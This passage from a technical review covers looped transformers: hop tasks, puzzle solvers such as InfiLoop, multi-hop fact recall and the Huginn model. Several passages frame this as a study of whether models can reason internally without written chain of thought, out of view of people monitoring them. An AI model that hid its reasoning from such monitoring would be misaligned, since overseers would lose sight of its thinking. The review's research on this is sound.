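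Suppose the original model would answer the same question by writing "Robert", "Maria" and "Paul". In the first loop of the construction, the block runs the original layers on the question. Its extra layers then find the most probable next token, convert it to the vector the model would receive if it read that token, and copy this vector to the first blank position. That position now holds "Robert" as if the model had written it. The second loop fills the next blank with "Maria", and the third fills the last with "Paul". A loop counter keeps the finished positions from changing, and later loops overwrite whatever the block computes too early at the remaining blanks.

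The theorem shows what a looped transformer can compute, but Saunshi and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and the proof gives no reason to think training would find them. The construction also makes little use of what distinguishes latent reasoning from text, because it reduces the result of each loop to a single token, which gives the next loop no more information than a written token would. It also needs more computation than writing, because each loop reprocesses every position, while a model that writes its reasoning processes only one new token per step.

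Still, the theorem shows that a looped model could in principle run an entire chain of thought, word by word, inside its loops, so the absence of written reasoning doesn't rule out hidden reasoning.

### Which method training finds

A transformer can therefore solve a hop task in two ways, by walking one hop at a time or by doubling. Sanford and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with two to six layers on strings of about 100 letters, and their results fit doubling. The four-layer network handled up to 4 hops with little error, the five-layer network up to 8 and the six-layer network up to 16. In the six-layer network, they found attention heads (the parts of a layer that choose which earlier positions to read) in layers 2 to 6 that read from positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. The jumps grow with depth, although doubling would not produce a jump of 3. This evidence rests on matching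 attention patterns to the expected jumps, since the researchers did not change the patterns to see whether the answer changed.

Merrill and Sabharwal also found in experiments that the required depth grew logarithmically with sequence length. They trained ordinary transformers to track five objects through a sequence of reorderings, and each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers.

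In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about looped networks. Each prompt listed the links of a closed ring of 16 numbered nodes in shuffled order, and the network had to name the node a given number of hops from a starting node. If the links lead from 3 to 11, 6, 2 and then 9, the node four hops from 3 is 9. They trained the networks on every distance from 1 to 15 hops, with no training signal about the nodes between the start and the answer.

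The looped network was easier to train. Four layers looped eight times learned the task in all five training runs, while an ordinary 32-layer network, with eight times as many parameters, failed in all five under identical training. With a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the ordinary network succeeded in four of five runs. So looping helped training succeed under a wider range of settings, but it wasn't necessary for learning the task. The looped network also received a marker for each loop and started with different initial weights, so sharing weights across loops may not explain the whole difference.

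Effective depth alone did not predict success. At the original learning rate, a 16-layer block looped twice never learned the task, although it had the same effective depth of 32.

To find the algorithm, Sesodia and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the position just before the answer. On eight-hop questions, the four-layer network looped eight times passed through the intermediate nodes in order, at roughly one per loop. The first hop took about two loops, and a later loop covered two hops. Doubling would have produced only hops 1, 2, 4 and 8 at this position, so the network appears to have walked through the nodes instead. On a ring of 16 nodes, a two-layer network looped 16 times made all twelve forward hops to a node it could have reached in four hops back.

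The number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the network had. With two layers and 16 loops, the network made about one hop per loop on eight-hop questions in two of the three runs examined, finishing by loop 12 and then holding the answer. With eight layers and only four loops, it made several hops in each loop. One loop is therefore not a natural unit of reasoning, even in a network that visibly works step by step. In the third 16-loop run, the answer appeared by loop 10 but the probes never detected hops 2 to 7, so that network may have used another method.

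The researchers also tested whether the network uses these states. They ran a second prompt with the same ring but a different starting node, copied its hidden states at the answer position into the first run after a chosen loop, and ran the remaining loops. On six-hop questions, two of three networks always gave the second prompt's answer when the states were copied after loop 2 or later. The third did so only when they were copied after loop 6. An untrained network gave neither prompt's answer.

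This shows that the copied states determine the answer, but not that they contain only the current node of the walk. In a stricter experiment, the researchers copied the state from a prompt with a different ring. If the state held only the current node, the network should have continued from that node along the links in its own prompt. It did so in only one of five runs, and in none with the two-layer, 16-loop design. When the researchers stopped the loop early and converted the state into an answer, they could follow every hop in only one run for each number of loops. The order of the steps is therefore well supported, but how the network stores them is less certain.

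The probes found a quite different pattern in the ordinary 32-layer network that learned the task at the lower learning rate. On four-hop questions, they found nothing beyond the starting node in the first 25 layers, and then all three intermediate nodes and the answer appeared between layers 26 and 30. The probes read only one position, so this network may have used its earlier layers to combine links elsewhere in the prompt, as the doubling method would. Sesodia and colleagues ran the copying experiments only on looped networks, so the comparison of mechanisms is incomplete. Still, a researcher who had studied only the looped network would have wrongly expected a gradual walk at this position.

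The training signal also affected the steps. When the researchers also trained layers 8, 16 and 24 of the ordinary network to predict the answer, it learned the task in two of five runs at the original learning rate. In those two runs, the intermediate nodes appeared gradually, though less evenly than in the looped network.

Whether a network learns to walk or to double may depend more on the ratio of available depth to required steps than on whether its layers share weights. Sanford and colleagues' six-layer network had too few layers to walk 16 hops one at a time. Sesodia and colleagues' networks had enough depth to walk, with an effective depth of 32 and at most 8 hops to cover forwards or backwards. The looped networks that solved 32 hops with an effective depth of six must have found something faster than walking, so loops don't always lead to walking. A proxy should also match the large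 model's ratio of depth to steps.

### Tiny puzzle solvers

Other small looped networks work on a whole puzzle at once and revise their answer many times. Wang and colleagues' Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), introduced in 2025, has 27 million parameters, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), introduced later that year, has 7 million. Both place one loop inside another. The inner loop repeatedly refines a candidate solution, and the outer loop uses the result to update a second state that guides the next round.

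*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces InfiLoop, which builds on TRM and also has 7 million parameters. The paper compares the networks on hard Sudoku puzzles, shortest paths through 30-by-30 mazes and two versions of ARC-AGI. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

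| Network | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| InfiLoop | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |

DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning, scored zero on the Sudoku and maze tasks and 15.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1. R1 dates from early 2025, and the comparison was uneven because the small networks were trained specifically on these puzzles. For Sudoku, InfiLoop had 1,000 training puzzles and 1,000 variants of each, made by swapping digits and applying symmetries. On ARC-AGI, the evaluation pooled each network's predictions over many transformed copies of a puzzle and kept the best two. Some of the success may come from the training variants and the pooling rather than the loops. The ARC scores also depend on how the evaluation is run.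 When Li and colleagues ran TRM's released ARC-AGI-2 model themselves, it scored 4.6 percent instead of 7.8 percent.

They mainly studied what happens when such a network runs for longer. In TRM, each loop replaces the previous state completely, so a bad update can erase a good deduction. They call this "latent overthinking". In one test, TRM's Sudoku accuracy peaked at 62.2 percent after 468 layers of computation and fell to 58.1 percent after 1,872. During the second half of the run, TRM put a wrong digit at least once in 20.9 percent of the cells it had filled correctly by the halfway point. Among the puzzles that both networks solved in the first half, TRM no longer had the right answer to 19.7 percent after 36 further rounds, while InfiLoop still had the right answer to all of them.

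InfiLoop keeps a running state h and moves it only part of the way towards each new proposal z:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

The step size γ lies between 0 and 1, and TRM corresponds to γ = 1 in every loop. InfiLoop computes γ by scoring the new proposal and comparing its weight with the accumulated weight of earlier ones, which fades over time. The network learned to score proposals during training, without direct information about which ones were correct. Proposals with more wrong cells received lower scores. The average step size was about 0.40 while the network was searching, rose to 0.91 in the round that completed the puzzle, and then settled at 0.56, the value it would have if all proposals received the same score.

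The score contributes to the improvement, since accuracy fell from 90.9 to 84.1 percent when the researchers trained the network without it. But the version without a score still took partial steps, and its accuracy was well above TRM's 58.1 percent at the same depth. Most of the improvement in this test therefore seems to come from not replacing the whole state at once.

Running InfiLoop for longer brought small gains. It was trained with 504 layers of computation per puzzle, and in the depth test it scored 90.9 percent at 1,872 layers, 92.4 percent at 3,744 and 92.74 percent at 24,960. (The 97.9 percent in the table is the score of the complete system, not of this test.) As Li and colleagues report, the network kept improving beyond 20,000 layers, but the last step used nearly seven times as much computation and added only a third of a percentage point. The network's stability at about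 50 times its training depth is more notable.

In the same depth test, TRM scored 83.65 percent at 24,960 layers. This is hard to reconcile with the overthinking account, in which its accuracy peaks at 468 layers and then declines. TRM clearly overwrites correct cells, but it is uncertain from these figures whether extra loops reduce its accuracy in the long run.

### Refinement in a single forward pass

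An ordinary language model has too few layers for this much refinement. InfiLoop's training depth is about six times the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, and the depth in its longest test is about 310 times that number. An ordinary model's layers also don't share weights, so it cannot apply the same correction repeatedly until the state settles.

InfiLoop's attention pattern also differs from that of a typical language model. Every cell of the Sudoku can attend to every other cell in each loop, so a deduction in the last row can correct a mistake in the first. In a typical language model, the end of the prompt can influence the answer but not the model's representation of the beginning. A language model also predicts one token per forward pass, while InfiLoop drafts all 81 cells and can change any of them later.

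Training also encourages the puzzle solvers to produce good drafts. It divides the loops into segments (12 for InfiLoop on Sudoku) and compares the network's answer with the correct one after each segment. An ordinary language model usually receives its training signal only at the last layer. This difference can matter, since the intermediate steps of Sesodia and colleagues' ordinary network became gradual when several layers received a signal.

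Large models partly resemble looped puzzle solvers. Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B mainly adjust the probabilities of candidates that have already emerged, which is a kind of refinement. But this refinement spans only a few dozen layers within a single prediction, and those layers do not appear to run a long search. A looped puzzle solver can therefore show how repeated correction succeeds or fails, but it is a poor proxy for a large model's no-CoT ability.

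A long written chain of thought is a closer counterpart, because a language model can use it to draft an answer, check it and try again. The failure that Li and colleagues describe would still take a different form there. A later step can contradict or ignore a correct deduction, but the deduction stays in the text, where the model and the people monitoring it can still read it.

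## Chaining facts stored in the weights

The networks in the previous section could read every link of a chain in the prompt. A large language model answering a multi-hop question usually has to recall each fact from its weights, and it can use a fact only in the layers that contain it. An ordinary network can therefore store both facts needed for a two-step question, have enough layers for both steps, and still fail to combine them. A looped network largely avoids this problem by running the same layers again. This makes it better at these questions, but we may learn less about ordinary models from its success.

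### Why one copy of a fact may not be enough

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two facts, "Alice's son is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Carol". To ask for the wife of Alice's son, researchers give a small network the three tokens "Alice", "son" and "wife", and the correct next token is "Carol".

Suppose an ordinary eight-layer network learns the second fact in isolation, from the input "Bob", "wife". At the position of "wife", the lower layers read "Bob" from the position before and look up Carol. The upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. In the question about Alice, the lower layers find Bob at the position of "son". The upper layers at the position of "wife" can read this result, but they would then have to look up Bob's wife, and that fact is stored only in the lower layers, which have already run.

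Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, traced the failure to this division of labour. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, together with many two-hop questions. The network saw 5 percent of the facts only on their own, never in a two-hop training question. After about 14,000 steps, it had fitted its training data but never scored above 9.2 percent on new two-hop questions about the other facts. It needed roughly 50 times as many steps to answer nearly all of them, a delayed improvement known as grokking. On questions that combined the isolated facts, it had made no progress after 2 million steps.

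The researchers found that the lower layers handled the first hop and the upper layers the second. They concluded that the upper layers stored their own copy of a fact only if it had been the second hop in a training question. For example, if Bob is also Dana's brother, training on a question about the wife of Dana's brother could lead the upper layers to store the fact that Bob's wife is Carol.

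*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) looked for the second copy by measuring how much information small transformers could hold. Suppose a function f looks up one fact. To find the wife of Alice's son, a network that can reuse f computes f(f(Alice, son), wife). An ordinary network computes f₂(f₁(Alice, son), wife), where f₁ and f₂ contain the same facts in different layers. For 1,000 people with 17 relations each, and about 10 bits to specify a person, one copy of the facts takes roughly 170,000 bits and two copies take 340,000. Memorising the answer to every two-hop question would take 2.9 million bits.

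Earlier research had found that transformers store about 2 bits of facts per parameter, and the two-copy account fitted this figure best. The evidence is indirect. Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and their probes could not reliably find the intermediate person. But the account also matched the networks' successes and failures, since the networks could answer a new question only if both facts had already appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions.

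### Looking up the second fact in the same layers

A looped network could run the same four layers twice. In the first loop, they find Bob at the position of "son". In the second, they read "Bob" there and "wife" at the next position, which is nearly the same situation as when they learned that Bob's wife is Carol. They can use the same weights to look her up, so the network doesn't need a second copy of that fact.

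Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using a data set the same size as Wang and colleagues', with the same 5 percent of isolated facts. They trained a four-layer block with one, two, four or eight loops. With one loop, the network is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it failed completely on questions that combined isolated facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has the same effective depth as two loops, also never scored above zero. The looped networks learned to answer these questions, after about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and about 2,000 with four.

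The looped network improved in three stages. It first fitted the training questions. The researchers could not reliably read the intermediate person from its hidden states at this stage, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Much later, it began to answer questions that combined facts in new ways, as long as each fact had appeared in other two-hop training questions, and the intermediate person became readable before the answer did. It started to combine isolated facts only when it had nearly mastered those questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* describes this as a shift from memorisation to composition, but the change may be less sharp than that. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that networks with shared weights followed the same reasoning path on familiar data before and after grokking, and that a network can grok without acquiring a two-step circuit.

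In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of "practised" and isolated facts for the two hops. Practised facts had appeared in two-hop training questions, and isolated facts had not.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
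| Practised | Isolated | about 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | about 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network failed only when the second fact was isolated, as the storage explanation predicts. Another experiment also supports this explanation. When the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from reading earlier positions, the ordinary network still recalled most single facts, but its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. The upper layers look up facts only for two-hop questions, so training on a single fact does not store that fact in them.

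The remedy also works on real facts, though less well. A looped network tested on facts about people from Wikidata scored 79 percent when only the second fact was isolated and 66 percent when both were.

### Longer chains than in training

A network that has learned to repeat a lookup might be able to repeat it more times than it did in training. Kohli and colleagues give the example of training on up to 5 hops and testing on 10, though their main experiments used longer chains. They invented 200 entities and 10 relations and trained each network on gradually longer questions. A network moved on to the next length only when it correctly answered 95 percent of new questions at the current length.

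In an early version of the experiment, networks trained on questions with up to 40 hops could answer questions with 80, which seemed too good. When the researchers swapped hidden states between questions, they found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations. In that data set, many different people could lead to the same final answer, so the networks could guess it without following the chain. The researchers then redesigned the relations so that no two entities had the same partner, which forced the networks to use the whole chain.

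With the new relations, a network trained with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight loops learned up to 16. Neither could follow much longer chains with the same number of loops. Adding loops at test time, without changing the weights, let the six-loop network reach 17 hops and the eight-loop network 24. Extra loops helped only networks trained with more than four loops. Saunshi and colleagues had trained a separate network for each number of loops, so this is better evidence than theirs that adding loops after training can help.

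Varying the number of loops from two to eight during training raised the longest chain a network could learn to 22 hops. The network needed more than 1.3 million training steps to master questions with up to four hops, but fewer than 8,000 steps for each further hop. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary transformers, by contrast, needed many times more data for each additional hop unless they were trained on easier questions first.

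Kohli and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers in the same way. These handled longer chains than a four-layer transformer, but shorter chains than looped networks of the same effective depth, and they could not answer questions with longer chains than those in training. A loop was therefore worth more than a separate layer on this task, although Schwethelm and colleagues found that it was worth less for text in general.

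Too many loops made the answers worse. The correct answer's lead in score over its closest rival grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Beyond 15 loops, the network trained with varying numbers of loops did not improve further on long chains. Giving the network its input again in every loop, which had reduced this "overthinking" in earlier work, did not solve the problem.

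The decline may depend on the details of training. Kohli and colleagues normally set the starting weights so that the block left its input unchanged. When they instead trained a five-loop network five times from standard random weights, three runs got worse with extra loops and two did not, though one of those two could not solve longer chains. A finding about overthinking from a single small looped model may therefore not hold even for another training run of the same model.

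### Following a chain through the loops

These networks can answer longer questions, which suggests that they go through the chain step by step. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, 2026) checked this by probing Kohli and colleagues' released models, and found the intermediate entities in the order of the chain.

They then changed the network's state partway through ten-hop questions. At one position, they replaced only the part of the hidden state that identified the current entity with the corresponding part from another question that had the same remaining relations. When they did this in loops 2 to 5, the network gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79 to 97 percent of cases, far more often than when they changed random parts of the state by the same amount. When the other question had reached the same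 entity by a different path, the network still gave the original answer in more than 99.5 percent of cases.

This is stronger evidence of a step-by-step method than Sesodia and colleagues obtained with links in the prompt. Their networks continued correctly from a state copied from a different ring in only one of five runs. In Massoli and colleagues' experiment, the state seems to contain a reusable representation of the current entity. Here too, one loop does not correspond to one hop, since one more loop was usually enough to change the next two entities in the chain, and sometimes the third.

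### Why plain looping can still fail

The looped solution works only if the second loop can use what the first one produced. Fu and colleagues tested this under harder conditions than Kohli and colleagues did. They invented two separate groups of 500 entities, with 5,000 facts about each group. Their networks learned all 10,000 facts but saw two-hop questions about the first group only. No entity in the second group ever appeared in the middle of a training question, whereas in Kohli and colleagues' data, an entity with an isolated fact could still appear in the middle of other training questions.

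A plain looped network with two loops answered 71.1 percent of new questions about the first group, but only 8.3 percent of those about the second. It got the first hop right in both groups. When the researchers converted the hidden state into a prediction after one loop, the correct intermediate entity had a probability of almost 100 percent. The shared layers could also recall each individual fact in one loop.

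The problem was the form of the first loop's result. When the network learns that Bob's wife is Carol, it receives Bob as the vector it assigns to the token "Bob". After the first loop of the question about Alice, "Bob" is easy to predict from the hidden state, but the hidden state differs from that vector. Fu and colleagues measured the similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It averaged 0.33 for the first group and 0.27 for the second.

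To test whether this mismatch caused the errors, they moved a trained network's hidden state partway towards the input vector of the entity it predicted. They did this between the two loops, at only one position, and did not retrain the network. Moving the state a tenth of the way raised accuracy on the second group from 8.3 to 25.9 percent. Moving it halfway brought both groups close to 100 percent.

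DiscoLoop builds this correction into the network. After each loop except the last, it computes

h′ = h + α × norm(Σ pᵥwᵥ)

where h is the hidden state, pᵥ is the probability the network would give to token v if it had to answer at that point, and wᵥ is the input vector of that token. The function norm rescales the sum, and α sets how strongly to add it. If the network is nearly certain of Bob, the sum is almost exactly the input vector for "Bob". The next loop receives this vector along with the original hidden state, so it has a clean version of the name without losing other information.

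| Network | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same effective depth | under 20% | about 0% |
| Looped | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| DiscoLoop | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When Fu and colleagues wrote the same kind of questions in simple English, DiscoLoop scored about 95 percent on the second group, while the plain looped network again did poorly. On three-hop questions about the second group, DiscoLoop scored roughly 65 percent and the other two networks stayed near zero. The gains in general language modelling were much smaller. In 440-million-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, the average score on seven standard benchmarks was 49.3 with plain looping and 50.5 with DiscoLoop.

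The separate groups may not be the only reason plain looping did so much worse here than in Kohli and colleagues' experiments. Kohli and colleagues' training data had about seven two-hop questions for each practised fact, while Fu and colleagues' had only two, and Wang and colleagues found that this ratio strongly affects how quickly a network generalises. Zhang and colleagues, who used the higher ratio, found a similarity of 0.68 between the intermediate state and the input vector in their looped network, about twice the figure for Fu and colleagues' network. More practice with two-hop questions may teach a network to produce states it can reuse.

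The mismatch also supports an explanation that Balesni and colleagues suggested for failures in large ordinary models: a vector that works as an output may not work as an input. DiscoLoop turns the result back into an input inside the forward pass, much as writing it out would. As a result, it chains facts better than a plain looped model, but it is less like the ordinary transformers it might stand in for, which have no such step between their layers.

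### The same steps or a different route?

These results suggest an argument against using looped models as proxies. Ordinary networks fail on isolated facts because each layer has its own weights, and looping removes that obstacle. A looped model may therefore succeed by a method that an ordinary model of any size cannot use.

The behavioural evidence supports this, since looping reduces the same kind of failure that Balesni and colleagues found in large models. Lack of depth alone does not seem to explain the gap between the two designs. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, which put the facts in the prompt, looped and ordinary networks scored within two points of each other on two of three tasks, although the ordinary networks had 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters.

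However, a large model may store the same fact in several places. Its training text mentions well-known facts in many contexts, sometimes as the second step of an inference, so its upper layers are more likely to learn them than those of a small network that sees a fact only in isolation. If f₁ and f₂ contain the same facts, f₂(f₁(Alice, son), wife) gives the same answer as f(f(Alice, son), wife), and both models produce Bob as the intermediate result. On such a question, the two models could pass the mechanistic test even though they use different layers for the second step.

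Zhang and colleagues showed that an ordinary network can acquire this ability without shared weights. They gave the upper layers of their trained eight-layer network extra training on the isolated facts. During this training, the upper layers received the kind of hidden states that the lower layers produce during a two-hop question, instead of the usual input tokens. The extra training included no two-hop questions about those facts, yet the network became much better at answering them.

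This result may also explain why Balesni and colleagues could not fix the problem by training the second fact into later layers. Those layers contained the fact but may not have learned to look it up from an internal representation of the first answer. This explanation would also fit their partial success with questions that combined an invented first fact with a familiar second one, because the later layers may already have had a usable copy of the familiar fact. Nobody has confirmed this explanation in the models they studied.

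To chain facts step by step, an ordinary model needs a usable copy of each fact at every stage where that fact might come up, so longer chains take more storage. A looped model can use one copy throughout. Massoli and colleagues confirmed that looping does not increase the number of facts a network can store, so the looped model's advantage comes from reusing facts.

Looped networks may also recall facts earlier than ordinary ones. In small networks that learned invented biographies, Massoli and colleagues measured when half of the information about a fact became readable. This happened 23 to 65 percent of the way through the forward pass in looped networks, depending on the number of facts and loops, and 81 to 88 percent of the way through in ordinary networks of the same width and effective depth. An ordinary network that recalls the first fact this late has few layers left to recall the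 second. The timing partly depends on training, since looped networks that received a training signal after every loop could recall nearly everything after the first loop. Large models may not recall facts this late, since Biran and colleagues found the intermediate answer about a third of the way through the layers of Llama 3 70B.

Large models may not work through the hops in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that answers can appear across a language model's layers in a different order from the hops, and that this mismatch is more pronounced in questions with more hops. It proposes that the model recalls many related facts with varying strength and then extracts the answer, instead of completing one lookup before starting the next. If that is right, neither two copies of each fact nor repeated use of one copy describes large models well in general, although either might describe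 how they answer some questions.

Researchers could test the redundancy reply with facts that a large model recalls equally well on their own but that served as a second step more or less often in its training text. If the model depends on extra copies, it should do worse when the second fact has rarely served as a second step. How often the first fact has done so should matter much less. In a looped model, these two effects should be closer in size.

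## Huginn: a language model with adjustable depth

The small looped networks described so far each learned one kind of problem. Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, was trained on a broad mixture of text, like ordinary language models. Users can choose how many loops it runs for each token. Its accuracy rises steeply over the first loops, but researchers who studied its internals have found little sign that it uses later loops for long chains of reasoning.

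### Design and training

Huginn has the same 2-4-2 shape as the earlier example (prelude, recurrent block, coda). The recurrent block starts from random noise and receives the prelude's output in every loop. According to Geiping and colleagues, about 1.5 billion of the model's 3.5 billion parameters are in the recurrent block, 1.5 billion in the prelude and coda, and 0.5 billion in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

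During training, the researchers drew the number of loops r at random as follows:

τ ~ Normal(log 32 − σ²/2, σ), with σ = 0.5

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

The first line draws a target that is usually somewhat below 32 but occasionally far above it, and the second converts it to a whole number. Half of the draws fall below about 29, and about one in forty exceeds 75. At 32 loops, close to the average, the effective depth is 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers. Running the 1.5-billion-parameter block 32 times, and the prelude and coda once, takes about as much arithmetic per token as running an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

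Training normally traces each error back through all the layers that contributed to it. To save memory, the researchers traced errors through only the last eight loops, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation. The prelude still received a training signal on every update, because its output enters each of those eight loops. But the model received no direct signal about how a state in loop 3 affected an answer after loop 32, which may have made it less likely to learn very long chains of steps. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the same kind of shortcut made loops less valuable in their models.

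Two earlier training runs failed. In the first, the hidden states at different token positions became almost identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. The researchers fixed this by changing how the layers rescale their outputs and lowering the learning rate. A looped model therefore doesn't necessarily learn to use its loops. The successful run covered about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics.

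### Where extra loops help

On multiple-choice benchmarks, Huginn improved quickly at first and then levelled off. In the table, SciQ has easier science questions and ARC-Challenge has harder ones. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers exam questions from many subjects. Random guessing would score 25 percent on each.

| Benchmark | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
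|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 47.1% | 80.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| HellaSwag | 29.3% | 43.5% | 58.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% | 37.7% | 38.2% |
| MMLU | 23.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 31.3% | 31.4% |

Accuracy on SciQ was close to its peak after eight loops, while accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance until 16. Going from 16 loops to 32 added about half a point at most. When accuracy levels off also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Geiping and colleagues found that it leveled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no example questions, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Extra loops seem to help the model use information in its prompt.

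The largest gain came on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Huginn solved none of them with one loop and about 42 percent with 32 loops. However, the model wrote out its reasoning in this test, so the result does not measure latent reasoning alone.

The next table compares Huginn at 32 loops with ordinary models. HumanEval is a set of programming problems. On GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning, but without the chat formatting that raised Huginn's score to 42 percent.

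| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 0.3 trillion | 25.1% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 28.4% | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| OLMo 2 (early version) | 32 billion | 0.8 trillion | 59.5% | 32.4% | 17.7% |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 31.4% | 34.6% | 23.2% |

The early version of OLMo 2 is the most informative comparison, because it was trained on the same amount of text with roughly as much computation. Huginn did slightly better on mathematics and clearly better on programming, but far worse on MMLU, which requires a lot of factual knowledge. Saunshi and colleagues found the same division between reasoning and recall in smaller looped models. But Huginn's training text was rich in code and mathematics, which could explain much of its advantage in those areas.

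Giving Huginn a relevant fact before each question also helped, raising its score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 38.2 to 49.2 percent. Geiping and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has memorised fewer facts but can reason well about its context. However, some ordinary models improved just as much, including the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which gained 12.6 points.

The researchers trained a twin of Huginn that ran the recurrent block only once, using the same text, to separate the effect of the loops from the effect of the training data. After 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 2.2 percent of the GSM8K problems using written reasoning, and Huginn solved 10.2 percent. The gap was smaller on SciQ, where the twin scored 73.2 percent and Huginn scored 80.6 percent.

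### More loops are also more computation

Huginn did about 16 times as much arithmetic per token as its twin, so this comparison cannot show whether looping is a better use of computation than adding layers. Geiping and colleagues leave a comparison with equal computation to future work. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) reports part of that comparison. TinyLlama, a small ordinary model, did better on GSM8K when researchers added loops than when it received the same amount of training computation without them. Running more loops when answering could improve the looped models further, but that used more computation.

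Even if Huginn did better at equal computation, that would not show what its loops do. They might carry out successive steps of reasoning, retrieve facts more reliably, or improve a rough prediction. The gains from extra loops are not specific to reasoning. Between one loop and 32, Huginn's score nearly doubled on SciQ, which mostly tests recall, and more than doubled on HellaSwag, where choosing a plausible continuation rarely requires a calculation with several steps.

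The number of loops a question needs is also a poor measure of how many reasoning steps it involves. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping once its next-token probabilities had almost stopped changing. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics. The stopping point depends on how long a prediction takes to settle, and an ambiguous question can take longer than a calculation.

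A looped model might also do badly with few loops because its coda has not learned to decode such an early state. Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, measured one form of this problem by adjusting the model's overall confidence separately at each depth. In a 543-million-parameter model trained at a fixed depth, the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit of extra loops. In Huginn it removed essentially none, which they attribute to the random loop counts in training. The adjustment corrects only overall confidence, so a subtler mismatch between the state and the coda remains possible, especially at one loop, which Huginn's training almost never used.

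Extra loops do not make up for a skill the model lacks. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports how accurately Huginn did two artificial tasks when given no example questions. On a circuit task, accuracy rose from 0.4 percent with one loop to 45 percent with 32, and stayed there up to 256 loops. On a task that required following hops, accuracy never exceeded 0.2 percent. Huginn fell short of the paper's minimum standard of competence on both tasks, so the paper draws no conclusion from these results. Still, Kohli and colleagues' small networks, which had trained on chains of hops, could use extra loops to follow longer chains, while Huginn, a general language model, could not follow the hops in this task at any depth.

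### How the hidden state moves

Researchers can measure how much each loop changes the hidden state without interpreting its contents. Huginn's state settles towards a fixed point at many token positions, but Geiping and colleagues found that it circled at others, such as the token "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. At the word "wrong" in another prompt, the state drifted steadily in one direction, and the researchers suggest the model could use such drift to count loops. They did not alter these movements to see whether the answer changed, so the patterns may have no role in the calculation.

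Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured these movements in a different model, a 12-layer transformer about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Layer 4 looped on its own, layers 5 and 6 looped together, and layer 7 looped on its own. For the state x after loop k, they calculated the size and direction of each update:

Δₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ

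The updates shrank rapidly, usually within 5 to 10 loops. The angle between one update and the next settled at roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so the state followed a curved path. The state moved much further when it passed from one looped region to the next. Pappone and colleagues conclude that loops make fine adjustments and moving to new layers makes larger changes.

If this holds more widely, another loop does not affect the state in the same way as another layer, which counts against looped models on the test of response to depth. But the evidence is limited, and the researchers describe it as observational. Each looped region started from fresh random noise, which may explain part of the large jumps between regions. A small update can also be decisive, as with layers in ordinary models.

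Their measurements led to a useful stopping rule. The model stops when the size of the difference between consecutive updates, ‖Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁‖, stays below a threshold for two loops in a row. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no loss in prediction quality.

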